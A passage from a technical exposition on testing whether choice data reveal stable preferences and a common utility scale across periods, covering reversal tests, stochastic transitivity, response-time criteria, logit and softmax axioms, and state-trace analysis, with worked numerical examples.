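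The next step is to sum the squares of the positive z values, do the same for the negative ones, and take the smaller total. A reversal is significant at the 5% level if this total exceeds 2.71 with two periods, 4.23 with three or 5.43 with four. In the example, the z values are 1.6 and −0.6, so the smaller total is 0.36 and the p-value is 0.27.

An order-constrained likelihood ratio test gives the same answer. The best-fitting probabilities are 58% and 47% without restrictions, and 58% and 50% if both must lie on the same side of 50%. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is again 0.36. Cha and colleagues warn that the ordinary chi-squared distribution may not apply under inequality constraints, and that counting parameters does not give the degrees of freedom. The critical values above come from a weighted average of several chi-squared distributions.

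With two periods, the test rejects a common ordering if there is a significant majority for a in one and for b in the other, each by a one-sided test. With 100 trials a month, that means at least 59 choices of a in one month and at most 41 in the other. Over more periods, weaker evidence can add up. If the chooser picks a 62, 57, 42 and 41 times in four successive months, the smaller total is 5.80, which is enough to reject a common ordering.

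These figures assume independent choices. If the choices come in blocks and preferences change between blocks, as in the true-and-error example, even 59 and 41 can be unremarkable.

A non-significant result does not establish a common ordering. To show that a ranks above b in both months, the investigator needs a significant majority for a in each month, which means at least 59 of 100 choices. The frequencies 58 and 47 therefore establish neither stability nor change. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober require evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone claims that a person's preferences are intransitive. That standard is reasonable for claims of reversal too, provided that claims of stability also have to meet it.

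### Near-ties and many pairs

A move from 51% to 49% is a reversal by the one-half rule, though few decisions would depend on it. An investigator can exclude such cases by deciding in advance to treat rates between 45% and 55% as ties, and counting a reversal only when a pair's rate crosses the whole band. But if the true rate falls from 55% to 45%, the test above will detect the reversal only about 6% of the time with 100 trials a month. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 835 trials a month.

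Testing many pairs makes a false alarm more likely. Five options make ten pairs. In the worst case, where every pair has a clear majority in one month and an exact tie in the other, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one. Dividing the significance level by ten brings that chance back to about 5%, but the tests then detect a reversal only if it is at least about as large as 63 of 100 choices in one month and 37 of 100 in the other.

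Checking pairs separately can also miss a failure of the ordering. Suppose that in both months the chooser picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each in 62 of 100 trials. The majority choice in each pair stays the same, but the majorities form a cycle. To detect this, the investigator takes each possible ordering and adds up the squared z values of the majorities that contradict it. The ordering with the smallest total fits best. Here the smallest total is 11.52, and if that ordering were true in both months, a total this large would occur at most 1.4% of the time. Five options have 120 possible orderings and ten have about 3.6 million, so larger sets need a search algorithm.

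Such a cycle rules out a single ordering, but not a mixture of orderings. As Cha and colleagues explain, any mixture must satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options:

P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is 0.62 + 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.86, so a chooser who draws a new ranking on each trial could have produced these frequencies.

### Stochastic transitivity

Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Transitivity has three versions for choice probabilities. All three apply when P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least one half, and they differ in how large P(a,c) must be.

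| Stochastic transitivity | P(a,c) must be at least | If P(a,b) = 60% and P(b,c) = 80% | Models that imply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | one half | 50% | One ordering with an error rate below one half for each pair |
| Moderate | the smaller of the two | 60% | Covariance probit, nested logit, elimination by aspects |
| Strong | the larger of the two | 80% | Logit, and probit with equal noise for every pair |

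Strong transitivity implies moderate transitivity, which implies weak transitivity. Covariance probit is Thurstone's general law, and nested logit is a version of logit that groups similar options. In elimination by aspects, the chooser repeatedly picks a desirable feature and discards the options that lack it.

He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, prove that a slightly stricter form of moderate transitivity holds exactly when one can write the probabilities as

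P(a,b) = F([u(a) − u(b)] / d(a,b))

where F is an increasing function that is symmetric around an even split and d measures how different the two options are. For a given gap in utility, people find it harder to compare options that differ more, so their choices come closer to a coin toss.

The one-half rule needs only weak transitivity, and strong transitivity is too strict as a test of whether an ordering exists. Suppose the utilities of a, b and c vary independently and normally around means of 1, 0 and −0.1, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then

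P(a,b) = Φ(1 / √(0.5² + 0.5²)) ≈ 0.92

P(b,c) = Φ(0.1 / √(0.5² + 3²)) ≈ 0.51

P(a,c) = Φ(1.1 / √(0.5² + 3²)) ≈ 0.64

Strong transitivity would require P(a,c) to be at least 0.92. This condition fails because the utility of c varies so much that c is often chosen over a much better option. The mean utilities still form one fixed ordering, and the majority choices agree with it.

The same pattern appears where the correct ordering is a physical fact. In 1969 Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. In one case that He and Natenzon describe, the inmates split evenly between two rectangles of equal area but different shape. They picked a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% over the other. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, also violated strong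 transitivity. They preferred call B to A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%.

Moderate transitivity holds in both cases, and it is more useful for prediction than the weak form. If someone picks a over b and b over c 95% of the time each, moderate transitivity requires them to pick a over c at least 95% of the time, while weak transitivity would hold even at 51%. But a fixed ordering does not guarantee even the moderate form. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who always ranks a above b above c, but errs 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25% of the time on a and c. This person picks a over b and b over c 95% of the time each, but a over c only 75% of the time. These probabilities also violate the triangle inequality, so no mixture of orderings could produce them.

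Random utility models need not satisfy even weak transitivity, as the mixture of three rankings with two-thirds majorities showed. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) looked for real cases among the 26 people in Tversky's gambling experiment and its later version by Regenwetter and colleagues. Four people's choices violated weak transitivity but were consistent with a random utility model. With 20 choices per pair, chance could easily have reversed some of those majorities. Still, a test for a common ordering and a test for a mixture of orderings can give different results for the same person.

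### When the majority choice is misleading

The one-half rule has not yet been tested. Suppose that a is better than b by 3 units of utility on 40% of occasions and worse by 1 unit on the other 60%. The average difference is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so a has the higher mean utility, yet the chooser picks it only 40% of the time. The one-half rule depends on the sign of the median utility difference, which can be opposite to that of the mean if the noise is skewed.

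*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that choice frequencies reveal nothing about preferences if preference means higher mean utility and the noise can have any shape, a result it describes as well known to specialists. The usual remedy is to assume that the noise is symmetric around zero, which makes the mean and median agree. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) likewise concludes that nobody can reject stable preferences without restricting the noise.

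Symmetry can fail for ordinary reasons. In one of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' examples, a person chooses between $1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. Their utility for x dollars is x^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 across occasions. They take the gamble whenever α exceeds 1, which is 40% of the time. But the gamble's mean utility is higher than the dollar's by about 0.05, because its largest advantage is greater than its largest disadvantage.

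The result in this example depends on how one compares utilities between occasions. The calculation sets the sure dollar's utility to 1 on every occasion. Setting the $20 prize's utility to 1 instead leaves each choice the same but gives the sure dollar the higher mean utility, by about 0.05. The one-half rule avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking on each occasion. Anyone who uses the mean rather than the median therefore needs evidence about how strong the preference was on each occasion.

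### Using response times

Response times can provide that evidence, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger utility difference on a given trial always produces a faster choice, without assuming any particular formula. Let p be the probability of choosing a over b, and let F_a(t) and F_b(t) be the shares of a choices and b choices that take at most t seconds. Their criterion for concluding that a has at least as high a mean utility as b is

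p × F_a(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_b(t) for every t

For every deadline, the choices made before it must include at least as many of a as of b. If they include more of a than of b for at least one deadline, the preference is strict.

Choosing an option within t seconds means that it was better than the other by at least some amount v, which is the same for a and b. If a is at least as likely as b to be chosen within t seconds, for every t, then a is also at least as likely as b to be the better option by v or more, for every v. The mean utility difference is the integral over all v of a's probability minus b's, so it cannot be negative.

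In the following example, a person makes 100 choices and picks a 60 times in both cases.

| Choices made within | Case 1: a | Case 1: b | Case 2: a | Case 2: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 45 | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If the same holds at every deadline in between, case 1 reveals a preference for a over b. Case 2 doesn't show which option is preferred, because the quick choices of b may come from occasions when b was much better.

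The response-time criterion may not rank options that the one-half rule ranks, but it can never reverse that rule's ranking, because with no deadline it requires p to be at least one half. In the example with differences of 3 and −1, all the quick choices are of a and all the slow ones are of b, so neither option is ahead at every deadline. The one-half rule therefore ranks b first, while the response-time criterion gives no ranking.

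If the noise is symmetric, the criterion always recovers the correct preference, given enough data. It also does so under standard drift-diffusion models, in which the chooser accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that without the response times, the drift-diffusion model reduces to logit, which links it to the models used so far.

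Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani applied the criterion to two experiments on choices between gambles. In one, 60 people faced 20 pairs 48 times each. In the other, 30 people faced ten pairs 20 times each in a brain scanner. The criterion revealed a preference for 57% of choices in the first experiment and 77% in the second. Limiting people to four seconds per choice made almost no difference.

Some of the revealed preferences formed cycles. One person in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, and the 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450 in 90% of trials. But they chose the 35% chance of $450 over the 41% chance of $400 in 60% of trials. All three preferences met the criterion. In the first experiment, the median person had cycles in 20% of the sets of options where the criterion revealed every preference, compared with 9% in the second. Alós-Ferrer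 and colleagues conclude that these people's preferences are intransitive, and that no model with transitive preferences and noise could explain the data.

This is too strong for samples of this size. The theorem is about true probabilities, and a majority of 60% in 20 trials is only 12 choices against 8. Suppose someone is indifferent between two options and their response times are unrelated to their choices. If we keep a running count of their 20 choices from fastest to slowest, one of the options will never fall behind the other in about 35% of cases, and the raw counts will then appear to reveal a preference. The researchers used estimated densities instead of raw counts, so their rate would differ. The theorem also assumes that the link between difficulty and speed stays the same. People who get faster with practice while their tastes drift would break this assumption.

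Response times help predict new choices, which is evidence that they carry information about preferences. In *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used the same two experiments to rank gambles that a person had compared with a common reference gamble, then predicted the person's choices between those gambles. The method requires symmetric noise. For each gamble that usually beats the reference, they found the time θ by which the person had chosen it in half of all trials. The utility difference that takes θ seconds is then the median difference and, by symmetry, the mean. Because larger utility differences produce faster choices, a smaller θ means a better gamble.

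The method predicted 76% of choices correctly in one experiment and 72% in the other, while the best of four standard models reached 60% and 59%. An earlier application to snack foods reached 81%. But in each experiment a standard model was better at predicting exact choice frequencies, which requires the same noise distribution for every pair. Response times thus seem more reliable for recovering an ordering than for measuring a utility scale.

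To compare periods, an investigator should apply the criterion to each one separately. People may answer faster in one period because of a deadline or a simpler screen, but the comparison remains valid as long as speed depends on difficulty in the same way throughout each period. A reversal is well supported if the criterion reveals a preference for a in one period and for b in another. Initial bias can still mislead, since people may choose a familiar option quickly without liking it more.

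### Choices that change with time or experience

Sometimes a stable ordering implies that the majority choice will change over time. A shopper in a hurry may pick a mediocre television because they haven't seen the better ones. Wei (2022), in *Random Attention Span*, models choosers who always take the best option they have noticed, and who notice more as they take longer. The key assumption, which rules out forgetting, is that the probability that a chooser has noticed only options in any given subset of the menu never rises with time.

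If everyone has the same ordering, more time cannot raise the share of choices that go to the worst option, or the combined share of the worst two, and so on up the ranking. Wei tests every possible ordering against this condition and rejects those that fail. Suppose the choice shares for three options are as follows.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choices | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Slow choices | 50% | 35% | 15% |

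If b were the best option, the combined share of the bottom two, a and c, would have to fall, but it rises from 55% to 65%. Likewise, c can't be the best because the combined share of a and b rises from 75% to 85%. Only orderings with a on top fit the data, although b was the most popular quick choice. Either b or c could come second.

With only two lengths of time, this test can never reject stability, because ranking the options by how much their shares rose always produces an ordering that passes. With three, the test can reject stability if, for example, the share of a in a two-option menu goes from 50% to 60% and back to 50%, since both possible orderings then fail.

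Wei also assumes that preferences are unrelated to how long people take to choose. If people who like option a tend to deliberate longer, the share choosing a will rise with time even if everyone sees the whole menu. Assigning deadlines at random would remove this problem.

A more general version of the model allows a mixture of orderings, with attention that can depend on the ordering. Wei tested it on online workers' choices between lotteries and did not reject it, but this version is hard to reject. If there are two options and a starts with a 50% share, this version allows that share to rise by a total of 50 percentage points and fall by a total of 50, in any sequence.

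People may also need to try things before they know what they like. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, study choosers who settle their preference between two options only after choosing each at least once. They start from the standard test for a single fixed ordering without ties. It requires that the chooser always pick the same option from the same menu and that the choices never form a cycle. For example, someone who picks a over b and b over c must never pick c when a is available. The test does not use the dates of the choices.

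To allow for discovery, Ferreira and Gravel label each option as tried or untried when the choice is made, then apply the same kind of consistency test to the labelled options. Suppose a shopper buys coffee b in the first week, coffee a in the second, and a every week after that. These choices fail the standard test because the shopper chose differently from the same menu. They pass the test with labels because the shopper had tried neither coffee before the first choice, only b before the second, and both before every later choice. If the shopper returned to b in the tenth week, the choices would fail both tests.

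The paper's five models of discovery differ in what choosers believe about untried options and in whether they plan ahead. Someone who plans ahead and knows that an option will be available again may try it just to learn about it, so choosing it does not show that they expected to like it most.

These conditions allow for no noise. A person with a fixed preference and a 5% error rate would have a 64% chance of contradicting themselves at least once in 20 choices, and so failing the test. For noisy choosers, the investigator can instead discard any choice between two options made before the person had tried both, and apply the test for reversals to the rest. A significant reversal among the remaining choices cannot be due to this kind of discovery.

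## Testing for a common utility scale

A chooser who keeps the same ordering may still lack a common scale, which also requires the utility differences to stay in proportion from one period to the next.

The test uses the multinomial logit process, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study as the case without initial bias. In this logit model, the utility function u is the same in every period and only the noise level λ_t changes.

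The log-odds of every pair in period 2 are therefore λ_1/λ_2 times what they were in period 1. To test the model, an investigator first checks whether a logit model fits each period separately, then whether the log-odds of every pair change by the same factor between periods.

### Luce's axioms within one period

Luce's two assumptions concern a single period. Positivity means that each option in a pair has some chance of being the choice. The Choice Axiom applies to any menu A and any smaller menu B inside it that contains a:

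P(a,A) = P(a,B) × P(B,A)

Here P(B,A) is the probability that the choice from A is one of the options in B. Given Positivity, the axiom holds if and only if the odds of choosing a over b are the same whatever else is on the menu. Luce proved that the two assumptions hold exactly when each option a has a number v(a) such that the probability of choosing a is proportional to e^v(a). These numbers are unique up to adding a constant, so their differences are meaningful.

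Data on pairs alone can refute the model, because it requires log-odds to add up:

L(a,c) = L(a,b) + L(b,c)

Equivalently, in three independent choices, the cycle "a over b, b over c, c over a" and the reverse cycle must be equally likely. If their probabilities differ, no logit scale fits that period's choices, so there is none to compare with another period's.

The Choice Axiom often fails when some options are near-copies of others. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom implies that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time. The commuter will more plausibly keep driving half the time and split the other trips between the buses. Investigators who want to measure a utility scale should therefore avoid near-duplicates or offer only two options at a time.

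### The Consistency axiom and the theorem

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues link the periods with one more axiom, Consistency. For any two periods t and s and any two pairs of options,

P_t(a,b) > P_t(c,d) exactly when P_s(a,b) > P_s(c,d)

If a is chosen over b more often than c is chosen over d in one period, the same must hold in every other period. A thought experiment illustrates this. People look at a QR code for t seconds and then bet on black or white, earning a dollar for every square of the colour they chose. For any given t, they should bet on black more often when the code has a larger share of black squares.

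Their theorem assumes that the options form a continuum, such as all amounts of money between $0 and $100, and that choice probabilities vary continuously with the options. Under those conditions, Luce's axioms and Consistency hold if and only if a single u and a noise level for each period generate all the choice probabilities. The function u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Once the investigator fixes these, the noise levels are unique too, unless the chooser is always equally likely to pick any available option, in which case any noise level fits.

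The proof starts with Luce's theorem, which gives a scale v_t for each period. A larger difference on v_t means a higher choice probability, so Consistency implies that v_t and v_s rank all differences the same way. If two differences were unequal in one period, Consistency would imply that they were unequal in the other, so differences that are equal in one period are equal in both. An option halfway between x and y on v_t is therefore also halfway between them on v_s.

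On a plot of v_s against v_t, the straight line through the points for x and y also passes through the point for the option halfway between them. The same is true of the options a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and of those found by each further halving. By continuity, every option between x and y is also on the line, so v_s equals v_t multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The constant cancels out of the choice probabilities, and the multiplier is the ratio of the two noise levels.

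To recover the utilities, the investigator picks two reference options, r and q, where r beats q more than half the time. Setting u(r) = 1 and u(q) = 0 gives

u(x) = L_t(x,q) / L_t(r,q)

λ_t = 1 / L_t(r,q)

If the model is right, the utilities come out the same whichever period the investigator uses, apart from sampling error.

With lotteries, the investigator can also check whether u obeys expected utility. A 50–50 mix of a and b should lie halfway between them on the scale, so the chooser should pick a over the mix as often as they pick the mix over b. Since u is the same in every period, this check needs data from only one period.

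### An example with three options

The table shows choices in period 1 and two possible sets of choices in period 2.

| | a over b | b over c | a over c | Log-odds, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 73.1% | 62.2% | 81.8% | 1, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Period 2, same scale | 88.1% | 73.1% | 95.3% | 2, 1, 3 |
| Period 2, different scale | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 1, 2, 3 |

In every row, the log-odds add up and a ranks above b and b above c, so every row passes both a within-period test and a test of the ordering. With a and c as the reference options, b has a utility of 0.33 in period 1. In the same-scale row, b's utility is still 0.33, and the noise level has halved from 0.67 to 0.33. In the different-scale row, the noise level computed from a and c also halves, but b's utility rises to 0.67.

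An investigator who had offered only a and c would have seen the same change in both cases, from 81.8% to 95.3%. One pair cannot test the scale, because some ratio of noise levels fits any two log-odds with the same sign. With n options, each period gives n − 1 independent log-odds. The noise level accounts for one of them, which leaves n − 2 ratios to compare with those in another period. Three options therefore give one testable ratio, L(a,b)/L(b,c), which is 2 in both period 1 and the same-scale row, but 0.5 in the different-scale row.

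With real data, the investigator can fit the six frequencies from two periods in two ways, with a separate logit scale for each period and with a common scale. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two fits is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 3.84. If the different-scale row gives the true choice probabilities and the chooser makes 100 independent choices from each pair in each period, this test rejects a common scale about 80% of the time. The test also avoids dividing one estimated log-odds by another, which gives unstable results when two options are nearly tied.

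If the Choice Axiom holds, offering all three options at once provides the same information. In period 1, the chooser would pick a, b and c about 63%, 23% and 14% of the time. In period 2, the shares would be 84%, 11% and 4% on the same scale, or 71%, 26% and 4% on the different one. More generally, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that when noise decreases and the utility scale stays fixed, the combined share of all options above any given utility cannot fall. Wei's model of growing attention implies the same, so a shift towards better options does not show whether choices have become less noisy or the chooser has noticed more of the menu.

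The test assumes that choice rates follow a logit curve. Suppose the noise instead follows a normal distribution, and its standard deviation halves between periods. If a is half a standard deviation above b in period 1, and b is one standard deviation above c, the chooser picks a over b 69% of the time and b over c 84% of the time. In period 2 these rates become 84% and 98%. The ratio of log-odds falls from 0.48 to 0.44, so with a large enough sample the test would reject a common scale even though no utility had changed. The error is small here, but it grows as choices approach certainty, so pairs with rates above about 95% are poor evidence about the scale.

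### Consistency with only a few options

Experiments use only a few options, and on a finite set Consistency does not guarantee a common utility scale. Suppose the log-odds of choosing a over b, b over c and a over c are 2, 1 and 3 in the first period and 3, 1 and 4 in the second. In both periods, a is chosen over c most reliably, a over b less reliably, and b over c least reliably, so Consistency holds. But the gap between a and b is twice the gap between b and c in the first period and three times that gap in the second, so no single utility scale fits both periods.

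This could not happen if the options formed a continuum. In the period with log-odds of 2, 1 and 3, some option z would lie halfway between a and b, so the log-odds of a over z, z over b and b over c would all be 1. Consistency would keep these three log-odds equal in the other period. The log-odds of b over c are also 1 in that period, so the log-odds of a over b would have to be 2, not 3.

With three options in a known order, Consistency tests only whether the larger of the two neighbouring gaps stays larger. Two unrelated scales would pass about half the time. More options make the axiom stricter. If we ignore ties, the gaps between all pairs of options can be ranked in two ways with three options, ten with four, and 114 with five.

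For finite sets, the investigator needs to test the proportions directly. A 2018 version of the paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues states the condition, which they call log-odds ratio invariance:

L_t(a,c) / L_t(b,c) = L_s(a,c) / L_s(b,c)

They prove that this condition, together with Luce's axioms and the requirement that the favoured option in each pair stay the same (named "Consistency" in that version), is equivalent to a common scale on any set of options. The result does not require the periods to be ordered, and they suggest t could also stand for a type of person, defined by age, nationality or intelligence.

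The 2018 paper also contains a condition on the speed of learning that can be useful when there are several deadlines. Suppose that for one pair, the log-odds of choosing the better option at ten seconds exceed the sum of the log-odds at two and five seconds. Under a common scale, the same must be true of every pair in which one option is better, because the utility difference multiplies all three log-odds equally and cancels out, leaving only a comparison between noise levels. An exception would mean that the chooser learns about some pairs on a different schedule from others.

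### State-trace analysis

Psychologists address a closely related problem with state-trace analysis, a graphical method that Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. They use it to test whether two measures depend on one underlying variable. For example, people's ability to recall words and their ability to recognise them might both depend on the strength of a memory. The analyst plots one measure against the other, with a point for each experimental condition. If both measures rise with the same variable, the points lie on a curve that never falls, whatever the exact relationship between each measure and the variable. If no such curve fits, the measures must depend on at least two variables.

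When the method is applied to choices, each point represents a pair of options. The horizontal axis shows the log-odds of choosing the first option over the second in period 1, and the vertical axis shows the same log-odds in period 2. The underlying variable is the difference in utility between the two options.

| Data | Points for the three pairs, from left to right | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same scale | (0.5, 1), (1, 2), (1.5, 3) | Straight line through the origin |
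| Log-odds of 2, 1, 3 and then 3, 1, 4 | (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) | Rises but bends |
| Different scale | (0.5, 2), (1, 1), (1.5, 3) | Falls, then rises |

Consistency requires the points to lie on an increasing curve. Under the logit model, a common utility scale requires that curve to be a straight line through the origin, whose slope is λ_1/λ_2.

If the logit curve is correct in both periods, the bent pattern means that the utilities have changed relative to each other. If the curve is uncertain, the utilities may be the same, with utility differences affecting choice probabilities differently in each period. Only the pattern that falls and then rises rules out a common scale without assuming a particular curve.

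This extra generality reduces statistical power. To show that the points in the different-scale row really fall, the investigator must show that a beats b more often than b beats c in period 1, and less often in period 2. With 100 choices from each pair in each period, both differences would be significant only about 40% of the time, compared with 80% for the test of proportions. State-trace analysis is more useful with many pairs, because they provide more opportunities to detect a violation.

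### Initial bias

Adding the initial bias α turns the model into what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a softmax process:

L_t(a,b) = [u(a) − u(b)] / λ_t + α(a) − α(b)

A fall in noise can then reverse the majority choice, as with the shopper and the familiar brand. If option a is better than option b by one unit of utility and bias favours b by one unit of log-odds, the probability of choosing a is 38% at a noise level of 2 and 73% at a noise level of ½.

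Bias also makes the log-odds of different pairs change by different factors, so a test of proportions can reject a common scale when the utilities are fixed. In fact, this model can fit any two periods that each satisfy the logit model. Let v_1 and v_2 be the two periods' scales, and set

u = v_2 − v_1, λ_1 = 1, λ_2 = ½, α = v_1 − u

In period 1, u/λ_1 + α = u + (v_1 − u) = v_1, and in period 2, u/λ_2 + α = 2u + (v_1 − u) = v_2, so the fit is perfect for any data.

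In the example, with c set to zero, the scale values of a, b and c are 1.5, 0.5 and 0 in period 1, and 3, 2 and 0 in the different-scale version of period 2. The construction gives utilities of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, with a bias of one unit against b. On this account, a and b are equally good, habit leads the chooser to pick a over b 73.1% of the time in both periods, and only the noise changes between periods.

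The same data also fit the opposite utilities, with c the best option and a and b equally bad, if the second period was noisier and strong biases favoured a and b. With only two periods, an investigator therefore cannot determine even the direction of preference without some other reason to think that one period was less noisy.

A third period makes the model testable. Bias is the same in every period, so subtracting one period's log-odds from another's removes it:

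L_t(a,b) − L_1(a,b) = (1/λ_t − 1/λ_1) × [u(a) − u(b)]

The number in round brackets does not depend on the pair. The changes from period 1 to period 3 must therefore be proportional to the changes from period 1 to period 2:

[L_3(a,b) − L_1(a,b)] / [L_2(a,b) − L_1(a,b)] = [L_3(b,c) − L_1(b,c)] / [L_2(b,c) − L_1(b,c)]

If utilities and bias are fixed, then when one pair's log-odds stay the same between periods 1 and 2 while another pair's change, the first pair's must also stay the same in period 3. In the example, the chooser picks a over b 73.1% of the time in period 1 and in the different-scale version of period 2. The rate must be 73.1% again in period 3, although the rate for b over c could be almost anything. If period 3 matched the same-scale row, with a over b at 88.1%, no fixed utilities and bias could explain all three periods.

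The requirement can be shown on a graph where each period is a point, with the log-odds of a over b on one axis and those of b over c on the other. Without bias, all the points lie on a straight line that starts at the origin, and they are farther out when there is less noise. With bias, the line starts somewhere else. Two periods can't test the model with bias, because any two points lie on some straight line, but a third point will usually miss that line if the model is wrong. The three rows of the example give the points (1, 0.5), (2, 1) and (1, 2), which do not lie on one straight line.

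With n options and T periods, the logit model without bias has to satisfy (n − 2)(T − 1) conditions across periods, and the model with bias has to satisfy (n − 2)(T − 2). Both numbers are zero with only two options, regardless of the number of periods.

The three-period test works only if the bias stays the same across periods. If each new wording of a question favours a different option, changes in bias can explain any change in the log-odds, and adding periods will not help. Habits that grow over a series of sessions can also change the bias. The test is best suited to deadlines, because an experimenter can mix short and long ones at random within a session.

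### Using instant choices to measure bias

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues deal with bias by adding a period in which the chooser has no time to deliberate. They treat the noise level at time 0 as infinite, so that the log-odds L_0(a,b) consist entirely of bias. Whatever changes after that is the effect of deliberation, which they call the weight of evidence:

w_t(a,b) = L_t(a,b) − L_0(a,b)

Under this approach, option a ranks above b if deliberation raises the probability of choosing a above its initial level, even if the chooser still picks a less than half the time. A shopper who picks an unfamiliar brand over a familiar one in 20% of instant choices and 40% of slower ones reveals a preference for the unfamiliar brand, though Davidson and Marschak's one-half rule would rank the familiar brand higher both times.

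The Intensity Consistency axiom links the deadlines. It has the same form as Consistency, but with weights of evidence in place of choice probabilities. If the weight for a over b exceeds the weight for c over d at one deadline, it must do so at every other deadline. The method therefore needs at least three periods, time 0 and two later deadlines. On a continuum of options, Intensity Consistency and Luce's axioms are together equivalent to the softmax process. The formulas for u and λ_t are as before, with w_t in place of L_t, and the bias of an option x relative to q is L_0(x,q).

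They also prove that two simpler axioms can replace Intensity Consistency. Preference Consistency requires that if some deliberation favours a over b, more deliberation does not cancel or reverse this. Ease Consistency uses the absolute size of the weight of evidence to measure how easy a choice is. It requires that if one pair is no easier than another at a short deadline, it is also no easier at a longer one.

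Choices between a single pair of options can violate Preference Consistency. If someone picks a in 38% of instant choices, 60% of choices after two seconds and 30% after ten, deliberation has first favoured a and then b. Fixed utilities and a fixed bias would not produce this pattern. But one pair cannot test the ratios between utility differences.

On a finite set, the weights of evidence must be proportional, just as log-odds must be when there is no bias. In a 2020 version of the paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that it is enough to add Luce's axioms, Preference Consistency, and the condition that the ratio w_t(a,b)/w_t(c,d) is the same at every deadline. This ratio condition is the three-period test with time 0 as the first period.

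Choosing always takes some time. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge that even recalling a habit causes a delay, which they think is safely under a second, and they leave open what happens when a deadline is shorter than that. People might then press keys at random. These choices would split evenly and hide any bias, and choices at later deadlines could seem to violate the model when they do not.

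An investigator can avoid this problem by using a short but realistic deadline as the baseline. Some deliberation will have occurred by then, so the baseline log-odds will not measure bias alone. But the changes from that baseline are still proportional to the utility differences, so the test remains valid and gives the correct relative utilities, provided noise is lower at the longer deadlines.

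### Evidence on the axioms

The published paper by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contains theorems and simulations but no experimental test of Consistency or Intensity Consistency. The time-pressure experiments it cites mainly test whether people choose better with more time. In the 2018 version, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that Ortega and Stocker fitted a softmax model to timed choices and found that 1/λ_t rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the time available. This fit shows how noise depends on time if the utility scale is fixed, but does not establish that the scale is fixed.

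The simulations test whether a plausible mental process could produce logit choices. In this process, the chooser starts with a random option, compares it with another, keeps the winner and continues until time runs out. Each comparison is a drift-diffusion process whose evidence threshold plays the role of 1/λ_t, so a tighter deadline lowers the threshold and makes every comparison less reliable.

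Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues ran this process 10,000 times on menus of eight imaginary snacks, using thresholds derived from a 2010 snack-choice experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues. The threshold was 0.849 with four seconds to choose and 1.442 with twelve. At these thresholds, the process would pick the better of two snacks one unit of utility apart 70% of the time with four seconds and 81% with twelve. When the eight snacks were evenly spaced in utility, the process made an average of 18 comparisons in four seconds and 32 in twelve, and the choice shares were indistinguishable from those of the logit model. The 2010 experiment also found no significant evidence of an initial bias, so the simpler model may be adequate for some laboratory choices.

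If people do choose in this way, an experimenter could estimate the scale twice, once from the log-odds of choices from menus and once by fitting the drift-diffusion model to the outcomes and response times of separate choices between pairs. The two sets of utilities should agree apart from their zero point and unit, and the thresholds should rise by the same factor as 1/λ_t when the deadline is extended. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose this comparison and say experimental tests of the process are still under way.

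## Telling a change in noise from a change in utility

Most choice surveys describe each option by its attributes, such as price, quality and waiting time, and estimate how much weight people give to each. An investigator can then compare two periods even if no option appears in both. The utility of option a is a weighted sum:

u(a) = β₁x₁(a) + β₂x₂(a) + … + β_K x_K(a)

Here x_k(a) is the amount of attribute k in option a, β_k is the weight on that attribute, and K is the number of attributes. Under the logit model, the log-odds are then

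L_t(a,b) = (β₁/λ_t)[x₁(a) − x₁(b)] + … + (β_K/λ_t)[x_K(a) − x_K(b)]

Choices reveal only the ratios β_k/λ_t. Software reports these ratios as the coefficients, usually after setting the noise level to 1. Two surveys of people with identical tastes will therefore give different coefficients if one group answers more carelessly, since doubling the noise halves every coefficient. (Choice modellers call 1/λ_t the "scale parameter", which has nothing to do with a utility scale.)

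### The Swait–Louviere test

The usual method for comparing coefficients between periods comes from a 1993 paper by the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere. It tests the common scale hypothesis with fixed weights instead of fixed utilities.

Suppose a rail company asks passengers to choose between journeys in two surveys a year apart. The table gives invented coefficients for the first survey and for two possible versions of the second.

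| | First survey | Second survey, version A | Second survey, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, per dollar | −0.10 | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Time, per minute | −0.040 | −0.078 | −0.040 |
| Each change of train | −0.80 | −1.55 | −1.60 |
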